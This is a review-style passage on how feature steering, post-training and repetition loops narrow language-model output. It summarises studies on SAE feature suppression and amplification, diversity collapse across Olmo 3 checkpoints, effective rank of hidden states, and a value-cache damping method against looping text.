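The feature's name may also suggest a narrower meaning than the feature has. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after the text that activates them most strongly makes people too confident about what those features represent, because most of the text that activates the bridge feature is unrelated to the bridge.

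Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

Even inside the range, changing a feature affected answers on topics outside its label. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the rate of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature specific to immigration changed it by about 4%. Since the tests were multiple-choice, they couldn't measure how these changes affected the variety of written answers.

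### A habit that exists before steering

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) first examined a kind of narrowing that occurs without steering. They gave three small chat models 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a recipe. Qwen3 1.7B used at least one of eight nouns (consciousness, emotion, existence, experience, meaning, philosophy, reality and understanding) in 81.7% of 2,000 introspective answers, but in only 0.3% of its practical answers.

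Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B had similar habits with different words. On lists of their own, the rates were 97.7% and 75.2%.

This is a narrow choice of topic more than a small vocabulary, because an answer of up to 256 tokens has room for many other words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also chose the nouns because they were common in introspective answers and rare in practical ones. They didn't test whether the same search would find an equally concentrated list for other open-ended questions.

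To find the responsible features, they compared average SAE activations in three groups: introspective answers with the nouns, introspective answers without them, and practical answers. They took the feature that best distinguished the first group from the other two and subtracted its direction at one layer.

The table shows the results at the strongest suppression used for each model. Lexical diversity is a sample-level measure, calculated by dividing the number of distinct words in a response by its total number of words. The table gives the average over responses as a share of the figure for unsteered answers to the same prompts.

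| Model | Introspective answers with the nouns, before | After | Lexical diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 93% | 9% | 0.65 |
| Gemma | 100% | 17% | 0.36 |
| Llama | 97% | 40% | 0.86 |

Suppression weakened or broke the habit in all three models, but the answers also became more repetitive, so counting only the nouns would give the false impression that suppression had widened the output. The noun rates come from 30 to 45 answers to three introspective prompts. The diversity figures for Qwen and Llama also include three practical prompts.

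Milder suppression preserved more variety but had less effect on the nouns. At half the strength, Gemma's lexical diversity was 0.98 of baseline, but 97% of its answers still contained the nouns. The trade-off was better in Qwen with another feature, labelled as an AI self-disclaimer. Moderate suppression of that feature cut the share of answers with the nouns from 89% to 56% on questions such as "Are you sentient?", with diversity at 0.94 of baseline.

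At half strength, Gemma's answers changed in a different way. The share with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The "we" voice was more uniform than the disclaimers had been, so measuring only disclaimers would make the answers seem more varied than they were. Removing one habit can cause a model to adopt another rather than give more varied answers.

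### A grid of conditions and strengths

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone, at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this tests only one cell of a grid. The rows are conditions: one feature, several features together, or a random direction that disturbs the hidden state by a similar amount. The columns are strengths, from strong suppression to strong amplification.

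The joint condition in Qwen adds the directions of three features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. These unit vectors overlap slightly, so their sum has length 1.91, compared with √3 ≈ 1.73 if they were at right angles. Steering with all three, each at strength 500, therefore moves the state about as far as steering with one at 1,000.

A standard detector flagged a response as broken text if it was under 20 characters long, repeated a word at least six times in a row, or repeated a character at least 21 times in a row. Text that keeps returning to the same phrase passes all three tests, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also checked lexical diversity.

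| Intervention | Strength | Flagged as broken | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, three features, practical prompts | +500 | 0% | 0.35 |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature | +500 | 0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature | −500 | 0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen, three features | −1,000 | 30.6% | 0.95 |
| Gemma, top feature | −200 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Llama, top feature | +10 | 0% | 1.08–1.09 |
| Llama, three features, practical prompts | +10 | 0% | 0.42 |

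When all three Qwen features were amplified, lexical diversity fell to about a third of baseline, but the detector flagged nothing. Strongly suppressing the same features produced the opposite mismatch, with diversity at 0.95 even though almost a third of the responses were broken.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests why amplifying features often leads to repetition. A feature tied to particular tokens mostly makes those tokens more likely, so at high strength the model repeats them. Some SAEs instead learn features that stay active over a whole passage. Steering with these features changed the meaning of the text and worked over a wider range of strengths.

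Amplifying Llama's top feature made the wording within each response slightly more varied than in the baseline. It also put the model's introspective vocabulary into 50–80% of answers about soup, engines and flat tyres, where it had been absent. Answers to different prompts therefore became more alike in this respect, but the study has no diversity score for the answers as a set, so the size of that effect is unknown.

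Amplifying Qwen's disclaimer feature also spread a theme across prompts. Two independent runs of Claude labelled 12 of the steered texts, written for various prompts, without being told which texts were steered. Both described a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic".

The differences between the models may be partly due to how strongly each was pushed. As a share of the average length of each model's hidden states, a strength of 10 is about 29% in Llama, 200 is about 26% in Gemma, and 1,000 is about 63% in Qwen. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised the strength in Llama to 17.9, or about 51%, suppressing its top feature cut diversity on practical prompts to 0.27. Llama's above-baseline score may therefore be due more to the moderate push than to the model.

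### What a random direction costs

A large push might reduce variety whatever its direction. Researchers can test this by pushing in a random direction instead. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so it has no particular connection to the concept under study. The researcher sets the strength so that the random push changes the length and angle of the model's states as much as the real intervention does.

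When a push is at right angles to the state, its length relative to the state determines both how much longer the state becomes and the cosine between the old and new states. If the push is 1.2 times as long as the state, the new state is √(1 + 1.2²) ≈ 1.56 times as long as the old one, and the cosine between them is 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64. These values are close to those Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in Qwen for one feature at −1,000, three features at −500 and random directions at −1,000. Pushes of this size are large enough to overwhelm much of what the state contained.

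The table gives lexical diversity for pushes of roughly equal size. The Llama figures cover practical prompts only.

| Direction | Qwen, suppression | Llama, suppression | Llama, amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Three features | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In Qwen, steering along random directions reduced lexical diversity by about a third, exactly as much as suppressing the top feature did, so the drop is no evidence that this feature in particular supports varied wording. In Llama, random directions did little harm while the features did a lot, so the direction clearly mattered. Without this control, researchers can't tell whether a loss of diversity depends on the feature they steered or would follow from steering in a random direction too.

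### Three features and an empty recipe

Suppressing three features together in Qwen also damaged some responses in ways that word counts measure poorly. These responses kept the layout of a recipe or a repair guide but filled it with invented names and codes. One was headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", and a set of tyre instructions consisted largely of capital letters and mentions of clamps.

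A detector for these placeholder codes flagged 7 of 72 responses, or 9.7% (95% confidence interval 4.8% to 18.7%). With 50 matched random directions, it flagged 6 of 2,400, or 0.25%, and three of those six were ordinary English such as "fiscal year (FY)". On the recipe prompt alone, it flagged 4 of 12, compared with 2 of 400 for the random directions. Seven responses are not many, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

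The claim that the damage requires three features is less certain. Suppressing only the philosophy feature, which disturbed the state by a similar amount, produced 1 flagged response in 90, but the confidence interval for that figure overlaps slightly with the one for three features.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested whether any three features would have the same effect. They chose five other sets that were active on practical prompts and matched them for overlap and total length. None of the 360 responses produced with these sets contained the placeholder pattern, but the text got worse in other ways. The standard detector flagged between 8% and 54% of responses, depending on the set, and lexical diversity ranged from 0.30 to 1.17. The set that scored 1.17 also had 54% of its responses flagged, so its apparent gain in diversity probably came from broken text.

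They conclude that the three original features can substitute for one another. If one is missing, the model fills the recipe with content from the others, and if all three are missing, only the format remains. If they are right, restricting several concepts together could remove the content that ties an answer to its prompt, even if restricting each one alone looked harmless in every test.

In Gemma, by contrast, amplifying three features broke 58% of practical answers, while amplifying matched random directions broke 1.7%. Its soup recipe repeated the word "human" over and over.

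### One vector, four tasks

The claim that a constraint restricts one concept depends on a direction keeping the same meaning at every strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

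These results contradict two parts of the linear picture: that pushing further along a direction produces more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

Transformer layers are nonlinear, so they can easily produce this behaviour. Let s be the state's component along some direction, and suppose a later layer computes

max(0, s − 1) − 2·max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

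The result is 0 when the strength s is 1 or less, rises to 1 when s is 2, and returns to 0 when s is 3 or more. The layer therefore responds only to a limited range of strengths, and another combination of the same kind could respond to a different range and trigger a different behaviour. Similarly, max(0, a + b − 1) is 0 when one of a and b is 1 and the other is 0, but it is 1 when both are 1.

For a vector like Hewitt's, limiting the hidden state's component along it would change which behaviours are available, rather than simply reduce one concept. A cap between the second and third strengths would block two tasks and leave the other two available. Reducing a push from the fourth strength to the third would replace one behaviour with another.

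One objection is that Hewitt trained the vector to behave like this, whereas an average difference or an SAE feature reflects something the model uses. Hewitt replies that averages of hidden states in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone whose argument relies on a vector being natural should define "natural" formally.

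The experiment proves that such directions exist, but not how common they are among features that researchers find by ordinary methods. Qwen's disclaimer feature is a milder example from an SAE. Disclaimers appeared in 88% of unsteered answers to questions about the model's identity, but in 34% when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen *amplified* the feature at 500. A contemplative voice replaced them ("I ponder on the nature of thought"). However, only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of recycled phrases. Gemma's switch to "we" is a cleaner case, because 89% of those answers were intact.

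Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features for similar switches. Their rule flagged one, but that feature produced single words separated by commas rather than a new voice. They don't take this as evidence that switches are rare, because at strengths that changed Qwen's style, the text was usually already repetitive.

### Why linear methods still work

Hewitt grants that adding vectors steers models well and that linear classifiers are good at reading concepts from hidden states. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) goes further, saying that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the view that concepts correspond to approximately linear directions. It attributes many difficulties to overlap between features, which can contaminate a direction estimated from limited data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone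 and Dunlap, 2026) says that most current interpretability tools rely on learned features, directions, or separate models that describe hidden states in words.

Some features behave much as the linear picture predicts. As the strength of a Qwen feature for humans making art rose from −1,000 to +500, the share of responses containing philosophical nouns rose from 0% through 10% and 50% to 99%. It fell to 92% at +1,000, where some of the text broke down. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question and found that the match with the target improved with strength for all seven. For four of them, the best match exceeded 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Fluency fell at high strengths, as it did in Anthropic's experiments.

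These successes are compatible with Hewitt's counterexample. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so a modest push can have a predictable effect even if a larger one in the same direction has a different effect. Researchers therefore need to test both a feature's label and its diversity score at the strength they intend to use. Suppressing Qwen's disclaimer feature at a strength of 500 reduced lexical diversity to 94% of baseline, while a strength of 1,000 reduced it to 58%.

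## Training a base model into an assistant

A steering vector or a cap changes a model only while the researcher applies it. Training changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later response. Many of the models in the steering experiments had already been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

Post-trained models give more uniform answers than base models. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites an estimate by Yang and Holtzman that the number of plausible next steps falls from about 12 to about 1.2. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) reports that base models gave more varied responses than their instruction-tuned versions in every model family it tested. A shrinking latent space could explain this, but the evidence for it is mixed.

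### The stages of post-training

Developers usually combine some or all of these stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model learns to reproduce example responses, written by people or by other models.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO): the model learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as a correct number or working code.

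SFT pulls the model towards the distribution of its examples, so narrow examples should produce a narrow model. Preference training can narrow output even without narrow examples. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best policy when training rewards a response y by r(y) but penalises departures from the base model:

p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(β·r(y))

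A larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward. The odds in favour of the higher-reward answer are e¹, or 2.7 to 1, at β = 10 and e⁵, or 148 to 1, at β = 50. Adding a steering vector to the final hidden state changes the odds between tokens in the same way, with the token's gain in place of the reward and the steering strength in place of β.

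### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The developers of the open model Olmo 3 released checkpoints from every stage of its post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. They fall into three lines:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, then went through DPO and RLVR.
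- Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and learned from about 2.2 million examples from more sources, without written reasoning, before its own DPO and RLVR.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They removed any written reasoning before scoring the final answers. Their four measures were distinct n-grams (adjusted for the number expected by chance), average embedding distance, the Vendi Score, and a classifier's prediction of whether responses contradict each other.

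The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Su and colleagues advise against using average distance, but the Vendi Score also fell, from about 3.4 effective responses in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. (Both scores use the same embedding model, so they aren't independent.) The n-gram measure gave a different result. On story prompts, Think's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content, so anyone measuring only wording would have concluded that post-training widened the output.

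Despite the −38 for Instruct, its own SFT stage increased variety. Instruct began from a checkpoint that had already lost 62%, and this stage recovered a median of 40% of what Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data is responsible, but they acknowledge that the recovery also reflects retraining a model that had already collapsed. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so the drops were measured at only one decoding setting.

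Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in variety across all responses with the drop among correct ones. Among correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but its versions solved 50–61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

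This comparison can't be made for stories, because they have no correct answer. The Vendi Score for stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language model judging pairs chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by up to 32%, but the answers stayed about as uniform as before, so the reasoning step doesn't explain the loss of diversity.

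### Counting the directions in use

To test whether the latent space shrank too, researchers run each checkpoint on the same texts, record its hidden states and find their principal components. Let pᵢ be component i's share of the total variance. Two common summaries are

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

Suppose the states vary in three directions, with variances 8, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total variance are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the effective rank is about 1.9 and the participation ratio about 1.5. If the three variances are equal, both measures give 3. When the variances are uneven, the participation ratio is lower than the effective rank because squaring the shares gives more weight to the largest ones.

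The directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the most useful. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten largest directions from the final hidden states of Pythia 1B, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test hardly changed, from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.225. The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest directions, so it could change little even if a model lost many small but useful ones.

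### Does the space shrink?

*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training narrows a model's internal representations, at least in small models. The study trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B in four rounds of supervised fine-tuning, followed by a short "refresh" on general instructions. After each round, it measured the model's internal states on the same 12,000 texts, using fixed responses rather than ones the model generated. The table gives effective rank as a fraction of the layer's dimensions. The last column gives the model's score on a new task after a small, fixed amount of further training.

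| After | Effective rank | Next-token entropy | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0.74 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 0.58 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | 0.64 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

The loss was greatest in the middle and late layers. Rank and entropy fell together, but any two quantities that decline with more training would do that. The refresh is better evidence that they are related, because both rose again after additional training.

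Liu and colleagues' tables don't report how varied the model's own responses were, so they can't show that its answers became more alike. The entropy values are also surprisingly high. If they are in nats, a well-calibrated model with an entropy of 4.34 would have a perplexity of about 77, far worse than expected for this model on ordinary text. The size of the changes is therefore less reliable than their direction.

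Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Tülu 3.1 8B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell only during RLVR. The range of problems the model could solve also narrowed during RLVR. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model did better after RLVR than before it when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. This suggests that it had become more reliable on some problems while losing less common ways of solving others.

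The two studies differ in model size, training data and the texts they used for measurement. Liu and colleagues also mostly trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. They took states from all tokens, whereas Li and colleagues used only the last token of each text. Any of these differences could affect the results, and no single finding about post-training covers both studies.

The Tülu result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a smaller latent space causes uniform answers. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety during SFT, the same stage in which Tülu's hidden states spread over more directions. This makes effective rank a doubtful proxy for the variety of a model's answers, though the two results don't directly contradict each other because they come from different models.

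Two other studies found little change in dimension. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that call for a one-word answer. After Guda removed the direction of the predicted token, the part of the hidden state that varied most between prompts had fewer than ten effective dimensions in both kinds of model. Tuning changed how this part was organised but didn't increase its effective dimension. *GRRR* (2026) found that SFT and reinforcement learning barely changed the effective rank of the weight matrices. If hidden states do lose rank, the cause is more likely to be how the model uses its directions than a loss of rank in the weights.

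### Why rank and variety can separate

Effective rank describes how hidden states differ across a collection of texts. The variety of next tokens after one prompt depends on where a single hidden state lies relative to the output vectors, so neither quantity determines the other.

Post-training could make a model far more certain without removing any direction from its latent space. In the toy model with tokens A, B and C, for example, three prompts might put the state at (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The effective rank of these states is about 1.75. Each state makes a different token the most likely, with a probability of 58% and an entropy of 0.98 nats. Multiplying all three states by ten leaves the shares of variance, and therefore the effective rank, unchanged, but it raises the probability of each most likely token above 99.9% and lowers the entropy to 0.001 nats. In a model that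 rescales its states before the last step, training could have the same effect by enlarging the output vectors.

A direction can also be present in the states but have little effect on the text. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared directions for rhetorical style in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the base Gemma 2 models, the direction existed, but adding it barely changed the output. The paper measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It never exceeded 0.018 at any layer in these base models, but peaked at 0.086 to 0.100 in the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning increased an existing direction's effect on the output, which wouldn't necessarily show up in the effective rank.

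When narrower states and narrower output occur together, there are several possible explanations. The states may have lost distinctions that the model needs to produce different answers. Narrower output could also cause narrower states, because a model computes its states from the text so far, and more uniform text gives it more uniform states. Liu and colleagues mainly measured states on fixed texts, which rules out this effect during the measurement but not during training on a model's own answers. The training data could also narrow both independently. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

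In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately narrowed the range of hidden states in Qwen 3 models while training them on mathematics with RLVR. For each problem, they took the correct solutions and recorded the final hidden state just before each one gave its answer. These states were already similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.84. The researchers added a small term to the training objective that rewarded the model for making them even more similar.

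Average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 3.8 to 6.2 percentage points higher than with the same training without the extra term. The chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts also rose for most numbers of attempts, so narrowing these states did not reduce the range of problems the models could solve. But the intervention affected a single token, at a point where every correct solution ought to agree. The solutions might also have become more or less alike, which solve rates don't measure. To test the wider claim, researchers would need to lower or raise effective rank throughout a response, hold the training data fixed, and compare many answers to the same prompt.

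### Missing answers or a changed default

A model that gives the same answer by default may still be able to give others. For example, it might recommend the same recipe every time but produce a vegan one on request. Dierking and colleagues call the uniform default "default collapse". They call losing the ability to produce alternatives on request a "loss of steerability", where steerability means how well the model follows an instruction to take a given view. In the terms of the first section, a loss of steerability is a loss of prompt sensitivity.

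One study used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end at a time. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. Their ability to argue the other side when instructed also declined with enough training, but more gradually. It lasted longer in free-form answers, where some checkpoints could still argue for a view they no longer picked in multiple-choice questions.

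A model that doesn't follow the instruction might be unable to recognise which answer fits the requested view, or might recognise it but not give it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by describing a view and asking models which answer matched it. When steering failed, recognition had usually failed too. They then applied a little more SFT to the fully trained Llama models, using these recognition questions. On new questions, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default answers stayed largely the same.

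The model recovered so quickly that the first round of training probably had not erased everything it needed to represent the other view. Dierking and colleagues point out that part of the gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of question. They also deliberately trained on one side of each disagreement, which is more extreme than ordinary post-training with its many objectives.

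Prompting alone doesn't seem to bring back all the variety of the base model in ordinary instruction-tuned models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned models' stories varied much less in meaning than those of their base versions, even when the tuned models brainstormed ideas first or wrote several stories in one context with an instruction to vary them.

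Changing the weights works better. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced one block of layers in a post-trained model with the same layers from its base version. They chose the block using a test that takes little compute, in which they asked for a random digit or letter in a given range and looked for high entropy among the valid answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best block was layers 12 to 17.

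Across three models, embedding diversity in poems, stories and jokes rose by 42.5% on average, while rated quality fell by 2.1%. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US national park, entropy over correct answers rose by 112.7%. Mixing the base and post-trained weights throughout the model raised diversity in creative writing by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. Replacing the same number of the earliest layers had little effect.

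So the rest of a post-trained model can still use varied content when a few base layers supply it. This doesn't show that the replaced layers still contained that variety, because the method restores the original weights. Liu and colleagues found the loss of rank in middle and late layers, which roughly matches the blocks where replacement helped here. Measuring effective rank in the hybrid models would directly test whether the two findings are connected, but the paper on those models reports only their output.

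### Fine-tuning towards a human spread

Whether a model's answers are too uniform depends on how much they should vary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For answer probabilities pᵢ, this is Σᵢ pᵢ². Its inverse is an effective number of answers, calculated in the same way as the participation ratio.

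Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers, and a model splits 80%, 10% and 10%. The collision probability is 0.38 for people and 0.66 for the model, a model-to-human ratio of about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

Skobelev and colleagues asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large social surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on real answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen 3.5 2B, which had started closest to it, reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

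On programming problems, where similarity was measured by program structure instead of exact matches, the four models scored from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, with 1 being the human level. The two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than the accepted human solutions, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four scores towards 1.

A short theorem explains why this should happen with enough data. The two collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01 nats, for example, they differ by at most 0.1. SFT minimises this divergence plus a constant, so a model that learns its target well must also learn the target's spread. The same reasoning may explain much of what happened to Olmo 3's Think line, whose target was the output of two models.

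These results are more about how much the answers vary than about their content. A model could split its answers 50%, 30% and 20% among the wrong options and still have a collision ratio of 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of human answers also adds new information, so the model could have learned the recovered spread from those answers instead of retaining it from the base model.

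## Long texts that fall into repetition

Output can also narrow within a single text. A model may start an essay well and then, a few hundred tokens later, repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit. Strongly steering a model's hidden states can cause such loops, but they also occur without steering, especially at low temperatures.

*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) links these loops to "geometric collapse". As the model writes, its internal states become confined to a region with few dimensions and can't easily leave it. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii weakened the directions that seemed to hold the states there, far fewer texts collapsed, so restricting the latent space appears to widen the output in this case.

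### Counting nearby pairs

To measure the confinement, researchers record the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens at each step of a text. Each step gives one vector xᵢ, and the sequence of vectors traces a path. The log-probabilities determine the final hidden state, as explained in the section on the last layer, so the path also reflects what happens inside the model.

The correlation sum C(ε) is the fraction of pairs of points on this path that are closer together than a distance ε:

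C(ε) = (number of pairs with |xᵢ − xⱼ| < ε) / (number of pairs)

If the points are spread evenly along a line, halving ε halves the number of pairs closer than ε. On a flat surface it leaves a quarter of them, and in d dimensions it leaves 1 in 2^d. The correlation dimension is the d for which C(ε) grows in proportion to ε^d. In practice, it is the slope of ln C(ε) against ln ε over a chosen range of distances.

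Effective rank and correlation dimension measure different things. Points spaced evenly around a circle vary equally in two directions, so their effective rank is 2, but their correlation dimension is 1 because a small piece of a circle is nearly a line.

A loop has a very low correlation dimension. If a model repeats the same 20 tokens forever and returns to exactly the same 20 vectors, about 5% of pairs have a distance of zero. Reducing ε doesn't remove them, so the slope at small distances is zero.

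Ordinary text also returns to similar states, though less often. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) describes these returns as textual skips, meaning that a writer could cut the text between two close states without changing much of what follows. The paper reports a correlation dimension of about 6.5 for encyclopedia articles, about 5 for computer code, and above 10 for text with its words shuffled.

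### How a small bias grows

The 2026 paper illustrates the collapse with a point that moves around a plane. At each step, the point makes one of several random moves, half of which pull it to the left and half to the right. Let m be its average horizontal position so far and β a temperature. The probability of a rightward move is

p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2m/β))

If the average m is 0.5, a rightward move has a probability of 62% at a temperature of β = 2 and 88% at β = 0.5. Each rightward move tends to raise the average, which makes the next one more likely. At high temperatures, chance moves undo this bias and the point moves between both sides. Below a critical temperature, it stays on one side.

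Multiplying the running average m by 0.9999 after every step is enough to free the point. Such weak damping can work because each new position has less weight in the average than the last. After 10,000 steps, the damping pulls the average towards zero about as strongly as a new position can change it.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii present this as an illustration, not a derivation of how transformers behave. But transformers do have a similar route for feedback. For every earlier token, each attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys to get a set of weights, then takes the weighted average of the values. If many of the stored values (the value cache) have a large component along one direction, so will their average. The new token's hidden state then shifts in that direction, and its own value may do the same.

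### Damping the persistent directions

Their method, Reinforced Mode Regulation (RMR), edits the value cache while the model writes:

1. Keep running statistics of the value vectors, giving more weight to recent tokens.
2. Find the directions u along which the values change most slowly from one token to the next, by solving Σ_Δ u = λΣu. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the values, and Σ_Δ is the covariance between each value and the next one.
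3. Among the eight most persistent directions, select those with λ above 0.8.
4. Subtract up to 70% of each value's component along the selected directions, with the largest reduction for the newest tokens.
5. Repeat as the text grows. Once every ten tokens is often enough.

The number λ is the correlation between successive values along u, and it normally lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the component along some direction is +1 for ten tokens and then −1 for ten. Of the 19 successive pairs, 18 match and one doesn't, so λ is (18 − 1)/19 ≈ 0.89, which is high enough for RMR to damp the direction. If the sign changes every five tokens instead, λ is (16 − 3)/19 ≈ 0.68, which is too low. Du and Tanaka-Ishii argue that, because of this threshold, RMR doesn't damp moderately persistent properties such as topic and style.

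A single round of damping partly removes the component along u, so two values that differ only along u become more alike but stay distinct. Repeated rounds along the same direction nearly remove that component.

The threshold doesn't separate healthy text from collapsing text very well. The largest λ was close to 1 in most layers even in a run that never collapsed, so RMR also edits text that was in no danger of looping. The clearer sign in a run that did collapse was that the second-largest λ fell towards 0, leaving a single persistent direction.

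### Fewer collapsed texts

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base continued the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Du and Tanaka-Ishii counted a continuation as non-collapsed if its correlation dimension stayed above 8.

| Setting | New tokens | Non-collapsed, ordinary sampling | Non-collapsed, with RMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 1,000 | 8% | 56% |
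| Entropy held at 1.0 nat | 1,000 | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 4,000 | 6% | 99% |

For the second row, they adjusted the temperature at every step to hold next-token entropy at 1 nat, the uncertainty of choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens. Texts still collapsed, so falling entropy can't be the whole cause of repetition. In one example, the text repeats itself without an exact loop, reusing the same sentence about Heidegger's view of human understanding and changing only the key noun, from temporality to death to anxiety.

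With RMR, two thirds of the texts still collapsed at 1.0 nats, so the abstract's description of generation as stable down to 0.8 nats is generous.

Damping the same number of randomly chosen directions at the same strength worked less well than RMR. This suggests that the choice of directions matters, but the random control may disturb the model less than RMR does. In a space of 100 dimensions, a random direction contains 1% of the variance on average. If the persistent directions contain more than that, damping them changes the values more.

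### What the measure has built in

Low dimension and repetition are linked partly by definition. When a text loops, the model processes nearly the same recent words again and gives nearly the same probabilities, so the points on the path move closer together whatever caused the loop. Finding that dimension falls as looping rises therefore can't show that confinement came first.

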